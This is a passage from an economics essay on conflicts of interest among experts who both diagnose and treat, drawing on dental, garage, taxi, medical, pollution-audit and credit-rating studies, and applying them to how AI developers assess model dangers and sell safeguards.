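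### One euro and a certain diagnosis

The stakes in these experiments were small. In the 2011 experiment, with prices of 6 and 8 and no protection, a seller gained 4 points, or one euro, by giving a buyer with a major problem the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one. The buyer lost 8 points, or two euros. Many students passed up the euro, but a company might not pass up the profits from an early release. Larger stakes increase both the temptation and the harm that an honest person would want to avoid, and experiments with stakes this small can't show which effect would be stronger.

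The sellers also knew for certain what each buyer needed, at no cost. An AI developer that is still unsure after testing can choose the more convenient of two defensible conclusions without obviously lying. Sellers in the 2011 experiment didn't have that option, so the results may understate how often otherwise honest people would give a self-serving diagnosis. The experiment also couldn't show whether sellers would have bothered to investigate.

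A few experiments do make diagnosis uncertain. In one by Balafoutas and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer discuss in their review, sellers could invest in a more precise diagnosis. They invested less and gave the wrong treatment more often when buyers had insurance. The researchers still knew each buyer's true problem and could count the errors, whereas there may be nobody who knows the true risks of a new AI model.

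## Undercover purchases and records from real markets

To catch an expert giving bad advice outside the laboratory, a researcher has to know what the customer needed. The most direct way is to send in a customer whose problem the researcher already knows. That isn't always possible, so other researchers compare the records of experts who profit from a treatment with those of experts who don't.

### A tooth that needed no filling

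Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the Swiss canton of Zurich. He had a patch of early decay between two teeth, no deeper than the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines, a dentist should leave such a patch alone. Four dentists working with the researchers examined him independently and agreed that he only needed to keep brushing and have the patch checked in a year. He took the same X-ray to every appointment. Another X-ray, taken after the study, showed that the decay had not advanced.

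Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550). They disagreed about how many fillings to do, from one to six, and about which teeth to fill, naming at least 13 different teeth between them.

Some of these dentists may have misread the X-ray. The man also had two even smaller spots of decay and a harmless shadow under an old filling, but these could hardly account for 13 teeth, and the four reference dentists thought the case left little room for error. Honest mistakes also wouldn't explain why the bad advice came more often from dentists with shorter waiting times. Those who recommended fillings could offer an appointment within 6.2 working days on average, compared with 9.8 for the rest, which fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice to choose an expert with a long queue. Neither the number of other dentists nearby nor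 the practice's price level made a significant difference.

In half of the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free opinions and was waiting for a reply. Dentists recommended fillings in 24 of those 90 visits and in 26 of the other 90. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 13 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. A second opinion from a website was also a mild threat, because the patient couldn't get the filling done there.

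Clothes seemed to matter more. In the visits without the website story, the patient received a needless recommendation for a filling 17 times out of 45 when he dressed as a student, but only 9 out of 45 when he wore a good suit and an expensive watch. One might have expected more needless recommendations when he wore the suit, since he looked wealthier.

Informed patients did better in research by Currie and colleagues in Chinese hospitals, which Gottschalk and colleagues describe. Test patients complained of flu-like symptoms, and doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them, but to only 39% of those who signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. A patient can learn a general rule about antibiotics and flu, but has to know the condition of a particular tooth to judge whether it needs a filling. Judging the dangers of a particular AI model is more like judging the tooth,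 since a customer who has read a lot about AI-assisted hacking still can't tell how capable the latest model is.

The dental study covers only overtreatment. To test for undertreatment, the researchers would have had to leave a patient without necessary care, which they considered unethical.

### Faults that garages missed

Cars don't raise that problem. Schneider (2012) made 91 undercover visits to garages with a car that had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light, all arranged beforehand, and asked each mechanic for a thorough inspection. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in a survey of credence-goods experiments, report that mechanics missed at least one of the defects in about 80% of the visits and made completely unnecessary repairs in about 30%. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The two figures for unnecessary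 repairs may differ because one is a share of visits and the other a share of repairs.

The garages probably missed the defects through carelessness rather than cunning, since a garage gains nothing by overlooking a tail-light it could have charged for. Bester and Dahm tried to solve this problem of careless diagnosis. A separate inspector who sold no parts might miss just as many faults.

Schneider also tested whether mechanics treat customers better when they hope for repeat business. In some visits, Schneider had moving boxes in the back of the car and claimed to be leaving town. In others, Schneider gave a nearby address and asked about a long-term relationship with the garage. Schneider paid $37.70 for the diagnosis when posing as a potential regular and $59.75 when posing as a one-time customer. But the diagnosis was no better for the potential regular, and the recommended repairs and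 their prices were no different. Drivers can compare fees more easily than they can judge a diagnosis, so it makes sense for garages to compete for regular customers on the fee. With only 91 visits, the study could have missed a small effect on quality.

Overcharging seems to be rarer, at least in Germany. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used tests in which the German Automobile Association checked whether garages charged for more repairs than they made. Only 6 of the 124 garages did. Overcharging was more common among garages in financial trouble and less common where many competitors were nearby. Rasch and Waibel acknowledge that having only six cases of overcharging is the main limitation, so the low rate is more useful than the explanations for it.

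### Strangers in taxis and bills for the insurer

In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas and colleagues (2013) sent three passengers from the same taxi stand in Athens to the same destination at almost the same time, in separate taxis. GPS devices recorded the routes. Because the right route depends on traffic and couldn't be known in advance, the researchers used the shortest of the three as the benchmark. They also calculated the correct fare for the route each driver took. One passenger behaved like a local, another said in Greek that he didn't know the city, and the third said the same thing in English.

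Over 348 rides, drivers took longer detours with Greek visitors and English speakers than with locals. Kerschbamer and Sutter report that the detours made up about 5% of the distance. Drivers overcharged 23% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers, typically by about 3 euros. They seem to have cheated passengers on what each was least likely to know. Fares are the same all over Greece, so a Greek visitor might spot a false surcharge but not a detour.

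This method misses any detour that all three drivers took, so it may understate the problem. Still, 77% of the foreigners paid the correct fare for their route, even though their drivers could have kept all of any overcharge and would probably never have seen them again.

Sellers cheat more when somebody else pays. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took identical refurbished computers to repair shops in Austria. Each computer had one disabled memory module, which produced an error message that any competent technician should have understood. All the customers asked for a bill, but some added that they needed it for an insurance claim. Mentioning insurance raised the average bill by over 80%, from 70 to 129 euros.

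University IT staff examined the computers afterwards. About a third of the increase in insured customers' bills came from unnecessary parts, which shops fitted only when they thought an insurer was paying. The other two-thirds came from billing for extra working time, about half an hour on average, for a repair that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the 61 shops declared the computer beyond repair. In a survey, repair shops said the main reason for the higher bills was that insured customers care less about keeping costs down.

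In another 400 taxi rides in Athens, drivers were about 17% more likely to overcharge passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, but did not take them on longer detours. People who buy security software for a bank or a hospital also spend their employer's money, so they may not push back much on a vendor's estimate of the danger.

### Heart patients and the doctors who could treat them

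Researchers can't send undercover patients to have heart operations, so Afendulis and Kessler (2006), in *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care*, used records from Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. They followed about 106,000 patients who in 1998 had a catheterisation, a procedure that shows where the heart's arteries are blocked.

Two kinds of cardiologist perform this procedure. Interventional cardiologists can also treat a blockage by angioplasty, opening the artery with a small balloon. Non-interventional cardiologists can offer drugs but must send patients elsewhere for angioplasty. Neither kind does bypass surgery, which is the job of cardiac surgeons. An interventional cardiologist is therefore like a mechanic who diagnoses and repairs cars but has to send customers to another garage for the most expensive repair.

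Comparing the two groups' patients directly could be misleading, because sicker people may be more likely to see an interventional cardiologist. Afendulis and Kessler instead relied on where patients lived. In areas with many interventional cardiologists, these doctors diagnosed 87% of patients, compared with 65.5% in other areas. Patients in both kinds of area had been about equally ill in the previous year, judging by their hospital days and bills. If the areas don't differ in other ways the researchers failed to account for, a patient's address works almost like a lottery that assigns the doctor. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

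By this method, diagnosis by an interventional cardiologist raised spending over the following year by $2,847 per patient, or about 10%. Deaths and later hospital admissions for heart attacks or heart failure did not differ significantly. The table divides the spending increase into five parts, each averaged over all patients, so they add up to the total apart from rounding.

| Source of the difference | Spending per patient | Deaths within a year, percentage points |
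|---|---|---|
| Angioplasty instead of bypass | −$1,024 | −0.06 |
| Angioplasty instead of non-surgical care | +$535 | −0.04 |
| Patients who had angioplasty | +$1,179 | −0.06 |
| Patients who had a bypass | +$1,744 | −1.20 |
| Patients who had no surgery | +$414 | +0.89 |
| Total | +$2,847 | −0.46 |

The first two rows show the self-interest that the theory predicts. Interventional cardiologists steered more patients towards angioplasty, the treatment they sell. But this saved about $500 per patient, because some of these patients would otherwise have had a much more expensive bypass. It also led to slightly more hospital admissions for heart attacks. The third row shows the clearest waste. Angioplasty patients diagnosed by an interventional cardiologist cost more than other angioplasty patients and did no better. Averaged over all patients, including those who never had an angioplasty,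 the extra cost was $1,179 each.

The fourth row is the best argument for letting one doctor do both jobs. Bypass patients cost more when an interventional cardiologist had diagnosed them, but far fewer of them died. A surgeon performed the operation in either case, so the benefit probably came from the diagnosis. Afendulis and Kessler suggest that interventional cardiologists were better at choosing who should have a bypass, or at choosing the surgeon. The higher death rate among patients without surgery is less certain because it is significant only at the 10% level. It may mean interventional cardiologists are worse at managing patients with drugs, or have less reason to try.

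Another possible explanation is that interventional cardiologists kept the frailest patients away from surgery. That would lower deaths among bypass patients and raise them among patients who didn't have surgery, even if nobody lived any longer. The lack of a clear change in total deaths is consistent with this. Integration seems to have improved how patients were matched to bypass surgery, but the study doesn't establish that patients as a whole lived longer.

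The spending estimate also shows an added cost only after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, patients in areas with many interventional cardiologists cost $578 less than patients elsewhere. Afendulis and Kessler argue that any remaining differences between the areas would therefore make their estimate too low. They may be right, but the estimate depends heavily on whether they adjusted for the right things.

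Later research suggests that some of the extra treatment may benefit patients, even when a doctor's colleagues profit from it. *Provider Integration and Treatment Choice* (2019) used Medicare records from 2008 to 2012 to compare the same cardiologists when they did and didn't share a practice with a cardiac surgeon. When they did, their patients were 5.5% more likely to have a bypass and used 2.9% more inpatient care, but one-year mortality was 0.28 percentage points lower.

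Afendulis and Kessler think a general ban on combining diagnosis and treatment would be completely impractical, because every doctor does some of both. They would consider paying interventional cardiologists more for diagnosis and less for treatment. They also question why American rules forbid doctors from accepting payment for referring a patient to a colleague but let them profit from treating the patient themselves, when both arrangements create the same temptation.

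### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Many Japanese doctors sell the drugs they prescribe. Iizuka found that these doctors favour drugs with higher mark-ups, though they will give up some profit to save their patients money. Afendulis and Kessler cite Iizuka's estimate that removing the profit motive would cut Japanese drug spending by 14%, which is a prediction rather than the measured result of a reform.

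Kerschbamer and Sutter also report a finding from Iizuka's later work that complicates the case for separation. Doctors who prescribed drugs without selling them ignored the mark-ups, but they also ignored the patient's share of the cost when choosing between a branded drug and a generic, which doctors who sold drugs did consider. An adviser with no stake in the sale may therefore give little thought to the client's costs.

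Lu (2014) isolated the profit motive with an experiment in Chinese hospitals. Test patients told randomly chosen doctors that they would buy the drugs at the hospital, which would earn the doctor a share of the money, and told the other doctors that they would buy them elsewhere. Doctors who expected a share wrote prescriptions 43% more expensive for insured patients than for uninsured ones, while those who expected nothing treated the two groups alike.

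Profit isn't the only cause of needless treatment. Gottschalk and colleagues describe a study in India by Das and colleagues in which 70% of providers gave test patients an unnecessary treatment, and the rate was high in both public and private care.

Taiwan began to separate prescribing from dispensing in 1997, three years before South Korea did. Taiwan's national health insurance had been paying doctors much more for the drugs they dispensed than the drugs cost them. The new policy barred clinics from dispensing drugs and doctors from owning outside pharmacies, but it exempted clinics with an on-site pharmacy and a licensed pharmacist. Clinics could also keep dispensing drugs for acute illnesses to children and elderly people.

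Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, measured the policy's effect. The government introduced it area by area, so they could compare clinics before and after it arrived, using clinics that already had a pharmacy as the comparison group. Drug spending fell by 7.1% where doctors actually lost the income from drugs, which means doctors who owned a pharmacy prescribed 7.6% more. The policy had no effect on prescriptions for the exempt age groups, which makes it less likely that something else caused the fall.

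The exemption undid much of this benefit. About 38% of the clinics without a pharmacy added one, especially larger ones, where the extra sales could cover a pharmacist's salary. Pharmacists' average pay roughly tripled, from $625 to $1,870 a month. Doctors who lost their drug income also ordered slightly more diagnostic tests, which they could still profit from. Across all clinics, the policy reduced drug spending by only 1.7% and total spending by 0.5%. An earlier study by Chou and colleagues found much larger effects, but it covered only the first nine months, when fewer clinics may have had time to adapt.

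Chen and colleagues also looked for economies of scope and found none. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure were no better at taking their medicine when the clinic had its own pharmacy, and they had no fewer avoidable medical problems. This fits Dulleck and Kerschbamer's view that separation reduces efficiency only a little for drugs but a lot for surgery. A pharmacist can work from a prescription, while a surgeon may need to know much more of what the cardiologist saw.

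### Scanners and mould

American doctors have used an exemption like Taiwan's. The Stark Law of 1989 bars them from referring publicly insured patients to a laboratory or scanning centre in which they have a financial interest, but it allows the same services inside their own practice. Chen and colleagues report that many practices responded by bringing them in-house, and that Medicare spending on scans rose by an average of 13% a year. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the increase was unnecessary.

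More direct evidence comes from Baker (2010), as summarised by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. Using Medicare data from 1999 to 2005, Baker found that doctors who weren't radiologists ordered many more MRI scans after they acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. Some may have bought a scanner because they already planned to order more scans, and some of the extra scans may have been useful. But we would expect this timing if owning a scanner changes a doctor's view of who needs a scan.

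Some American states, including Texas and New York, have a stricter rule for mould, which bars a licensed firm from both assessing and removing it on the same job. But an assessor may still be careless, and two firms that regularly recommend each other could recreate much of the conflict of interest. To find out whether assessments have become more accurate, somebody would have to check a sample of them against the actual condition of the buildings, as the dental researchers did with the tooth.

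Rules of this kind have to specify which activities they cover. If a law stopped an AI developer from selling safeguards for a model it had tested, the developer might build the safeguards into the model and charge more for access, much as the Taiwanese clinics hired pharmacists.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

In all these markets, experts earn more by finding a problem. California's vehicle inspections seem at first to give garages the same incentive to fail too many cars. Drivers needed an emissions certificate every two years, and the private garages that tested cars could also repair those that failed.

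*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) draws on Hubbard's earlier comparison of car inspections by private garages and by state officials, who tested about 2,500 cars a year at random by the roadside. The officials' results had no consequences for the drivers, so nobody had a reason to influence them. Allowing for differences between the cars, private garages failed about 20%, compared with about 40% for the officials. A garage inspector could help a car pass by warming up the engine before testing the exhaust, or by being lenient when checking the equipment under the hood.

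The garages were giving drivers the certificate they mainly wanted, since a cleaner exhaust does little for the driver. Hubbard found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Over the long run, failing one more car per month cost a garage about $47 a month in lost inspection profits. Dealerships were not lenient with newer cars, whose warranties paid for emissions repairs, so a failure cost the driver little.

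Chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did. Hubbard attributes this to inspectors in large businesses gaining less personally from keeping a customer. The state had tried to prevent leniency by controlling parts of the test with software and sending undercover officials with cars designed to fail, but the gap remained.

Of these markets, this one most resembles a developer's assessment of its own model. A false pass in California harmed people who breathed the air and had no say in which garage the driver chose, much as a false pass for an AI model could harm people who have never used it. In both cases, the party paying for the repair wants to hear that none is necessary. The developer's position is worse in one respect, because it is both the driver and the inspector and doesn't have to find a lenient garage. An outside evaluator that needs the developer's permission for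 its next test is more like the garage.

Selling protection to customers is more like the dental market, because the seller earns more by reporting a serious problem. Companies that have just built a security product and need buyers may behave like the dentists with empty appointment books.

The heart study is the most relevant to the drawbacks of separation. Designing a filter against biological misuse probably requires detailed knowledge of how testers got dangerous answers out of the model, so a developer barred from using its own test results might build a worse filter. A general code scanner for hospitals depends much less on those details, and selling it looks more like dispensing pills. If the comparison holds, a rule separating the sale of security products from risk assessment would have smaller drawbacks than a rule that stopped developers from both testing and protecting their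 own models.

Hubbard could quantify the garages' leniency because California also had results from officials who gained nothing from either a pass or a failure. A roadside test of a car's exhaust measures the pollution itself, but even an impartial AI tester can measure only what a model does in tests.

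## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

An assessor who doesn't sell the remedy can still have a reason to misdiagnose the problem, because the client may want a particular answer. California's garages passed dirty cars partly so that drivers would come back for the next test. A company that hires an outside inspector can exert the same pressure, and the best evidence on how to reduce it comes from factories in western India.

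### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to send a yearly audit to the state pollution regulator. Each factory in the group described here chose and paid a private audit firm. The auditors had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and recommend improvements.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements, even though the rules were strict on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

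Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. A lottery left 240 of them under the usual rules and put 233 under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
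- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

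The colleges also made surprise measurements at some factories audited under the usual rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

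Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits and the auditors reported 85%, so about 29% of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, but a suspicious number of particle readings still fell just below the limit.

About six months after the last audit, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The improvement came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average also depends on a few very dirty factories under the usual rules. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the factories had histories of violations.

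Only the worst polluters responded, probably because they had the most to lose from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

Increasing government inspections had a smaller effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), by the same team, describes a parallel experiment in which retired officials roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year. The regulator cited more factories for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in the preliminary results.

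### One auditor, two sets of rules

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new rules than at one under the old. This suggests that the reform changed auditors' behaviour and didn't just attract honest auditors, who might have been keener to apply to work under the new rules.

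The firm was presumably just as honest and well equipped at both factories, so the incentives are the most likely explanation. Higher income can't explain the difference, because a firm that earned more from the new system could have spent the money on better work everywhere. The evidence is a little weaker when the comparison uses only readings that the colleges repeated. The same firms still appear more accurate under the new rules, but the sample is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

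The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every factory in the reformed group got all four, and Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each one separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. A reputation for leniency also remains valuable if the factory still picks the auditor, even when somebody checks the work.

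Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms also became more accurate at ordinary factories after one of their readings at such a factory had been rechecked, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

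Extra pay alone probably wasn't enough to make auditors report honestly. The reform paid an auditor an average of 21,000 rupees more per factory, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements properly would cost 26,000 rupees more than not taking them. An average auditor who had been inventing results would have lost money by becoming honest, unless dishonesty put future work at risk.

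The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's costs at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but the estimate depends on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leaves out some of the cost of reducing it. They also warned that the benefits might shrink over time if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but in the early 1970s the big agencies began charging the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so researchers can compare how the two agencies rated the same bonds during the four years when issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

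*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) found that Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P when only Moody's charged issuers. Once S&P also charged them, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

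The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could reflect bias, or it could arise because paying clients share more inside information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better and faster at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have been deserved. The pattern doesn't show which explanation is right, because the issuers that paid the most may also have had the most information to share.

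More recent comparisons don't favour either arrangement. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

Investors also have reasons to want inaccurate ratings. Some must hold extra capital against bonds rated as risky, so they benefit when a risky bond gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest. In an experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), business students playing rating analysts learned whether an important client had bet on or against a company. Their ratings tended to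 favour the client's position, though less so when the company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating.

A rating agency paid by investors may still make agencies paid by issuers more responsive to risk. According to CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014), S&P's ratings responded more to changes in a company's credit risk once Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, also covered that company.

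Evidence is mixed on whether a second rating paid for by the issuer signals lower risk. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, by Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, examined collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt sold in slices, with the safest slices repaid first. It found that slices rated AAA, the top rating, by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than slices rated AAA by only one of them. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) instead reports that slices with a single rater were more likely to be downgraded later. The two analyses use different outcomes, and neither shows that a second agency chosen by the seller is a dependable check.

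### Two departments of one agency

Agencies differ in many ways besides who pays them, so *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang) compares two departments of the same agency. The ratings department dealt with the banks that sold CDOs and helped bring in their business. The surveillance department monitored each CDO afterwards. Both used the same computer model but chose their own inputs, such as how likely the debts in a pool were to default together.

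For 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007, the surveillance department's first report came within 180 days of the original rating. On average, it estimated a higher chance than the ratings department had that the underlying debts would default together, and it rated those debts about a third of a notch lower. Its pessimism about joint defaults was justified, because CDOs were more likely to lose their AAA rating later when it had been more pessimistic than the ratings department.

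The surveillance analysts also had the benefit of seeing each pool a little later. But the differences remained for pools that were already nearly complete when they were first rated, and for the years before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. Greater skill or resources also seem unlikely to explain the differences, since people in the industry generally believed that the ratings department had better pay and more staff.

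The agency apparently made little use of the warnings. About a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test for an AAA rating when the test used the surveillance department's figures. A second review by people who don't need the client's business can therefore produce a better diagnosis and still change nothing, if people who do need the business decide how to act on it.

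### A ban on selling other services

Public companies in the United States also choose and pay their auditors. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 107–204* (2002), better known as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, left that arrangement in place and restricted what else an auditor could sell to the company. An accounting firm may not provide an audit client with:

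- bookkeeping or financial information systems
- valuations or actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management or personnel functions
- brokerage, investment advice or investment banking
- legal services, or expert services unrelated to the audit

An oversight board created by the same law can add to the list or grant exemptions. An audit firm can still give a client tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it in advance, and the firm can sell any of these services to companies it doesn't audit.

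An accounting firm that sells computer systems to a company it audits gains by keeping the managers happy, which may mean overlooking faults, whereas a garage that sells coolers gains by finding them. But a firm that has built a client's systems may understand the client's accounts better.

*The Impact of Auditor-Provided Non-Audit Services on Audit Quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews 124 publications. The most common result was no significant relationship between consulting fees and actual audit quality. Investors and lenders, however, mostly trusted the accounts less when these fees were high. The review concludes that banning auditors from providing these services may improve confidence in audits more than it improves audit quality.

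Researchers can't observe audit quality directly. One of the better signs of it is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that didn't. Fees for financial information systems and internal auditing, both of which Congress had banned by 2004, had no significant association with restatements. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer restatements, while some evidence linked unspecified services to more of them.

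Other studies contradict each other, sometimes despite using similar methods. According to Quick and colleagues, Frankel and others found in 2002 that companies paying higher consulting fees were more likely to manage their earnings, judging by accounting adjustments and by how often they met analysts' forecasts. A year later, Ashbaugh and others found that the fees were linked to only one of two measures of the adjustments, and not to meeting forecasts. Most British studies find that consulting fees are associated with worse audits, while most from the United States, Australia and New Zealand don't.

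These measures are crude because managers can have honest reasons for an accounting adjustment, and restatements are rare. The studies also capture only the net effect of consulting, so a finding of no effect could mean either that consulting does nothing or that the auditor's better knowledge offsets the loss of independence.

Selling consulting may also harm audits across a whole office, including those of clients that don't buy it. Mendoza College of Business' *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* reports that in American audits from 2005 to 2015, offices that concentrated on consulting did worse audits, as measured by restatements, even for clients that bought no consulting. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes another study, covering 561 offices, which found that offices turned to other services when audit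 fees fell, and that restatements then increased. A client-by-client ban on consulting doesn't stop an office from losing interest in auditing. Britain has gone further and told its four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices as separate operations by June 2024.

The Sarbanes-Oxley ban removes one reason for an auditor to please a client but leaves the main one, the audit fee. This may be why the ban's effects are so hard to find. The comparison with Gujarat is loose, though, because American auditors already faced lawsuits and had valuable reputations to protect, and nobody could check their work as exactly as the colleges checked chimney emissions.

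### Selection, payment and rechecking

Independence is therefore at least three different things, and an assessor can have one without the others.

| Arrangement | Who selects the assessor | Who pays | Who rechecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gujarat audit | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody |
| Reformed Gujarat audit | A lottery | A central pool | Engineering colleges |
| Rating paid for by the issuer | The issuer | The issuer | The agency's own surveillance staff |
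| Rating paid for by investors | Investors | Investors | Investors who compare agencies |
| US company audit since 2002 | The company | The company | The oversight board |

Rules that only forbid AI evaluators from holding financial stakes or running side businesses would belong in the last row of this table at best, because the developer would still choose and pay the evaluator.

Rechecking an audit depends on having a correct answer that someone can measure. The colleges that rechecked audits in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same spot with the same methods, so a large difference from the auditor's reading was good evidence of a bad audit. A credit rating is harder to check because it is a probability, and one default doesn't prove it wrong. AI evaluation falls somewhere in between. A second tester with the same version of a model can repeat a hacking test and compare the scores,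 but can't measure the chance that the model will contribute to a disaster. Paying evaluators for accuracy could therefore work for test scores, but for the overall judgement it might only teach them to agree with whoever does the rechecking.

Rechecks also work better on assessors who do many similar jobs. If each factory has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents results at ten factories has an 89% chance of facing at least one. An evaluator that tests two frontier models a year and invents both results has only a 36% chance, so rechecks would have to be much more frequent.

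A lottery for choosing assessors needs a body with the authority to impose the result. Gujarat's factories accepted auditors they hadn't chosen because the regulator required it and could shut them down. A lottery alone would not get an evaluator into an AI company, so proposals for licensed AI verifiers would need to provide that authority. The same body could also collect the money to pay assessors. The American oversight board is already funded this way, through a compulsory fee that companies share according to their market value. The fee for each assessment also has to cover the cost of honest work, which the ordinary price in Gujarat did not.

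Finally, the choice between assessors matters only if enough of them are qualified. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms doing fairly standard work, and more volunteered than the experiment could use. Financial auditors need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. Testing an AI model for biological dangers takes rarer skills than sampling waste water. If only two or three organisations can do it, a lottery will keep sending the same people back to the same developers.

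## How AI developers have assessed dangers and supplied safeguards

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic was therefore both diagnosing the danger and supplying the protection. Outsiders have since checked part of the diagnosis.

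### Who paid for Glasswing

Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

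Anthropic therefore bore much of the cost at first, though the credits cost it less than their face value if the listed price included a profit. Companies also commonly offer free credits to win customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, and that by early June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

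Anthropic was also selling protection to a wider market. CRN's *Anthropic Launches Claude Security* reports that the company had announced its code scanner, now called Claude Security, in late February. On 30 April, three weeks after the Mythos warning, Anthropic opened a test version to all its Enterprise customers. Its announcement, *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), said the next generation of models would be particularly effective at exploiting software flaws and urged organisations to act now. The scanner ran on Opus 4.7, a publicly available model that six security vendors were also building into their products. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the scanner now runs on Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos Preview.

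Anthropic therefore already had something to sell when it warned of the danger. But the warning concerned a new model with new test results. A danger rating that rose without new results would be more suspicious.

### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival developer OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Anthropic had offered $100 million in credits rather than charging that amount.

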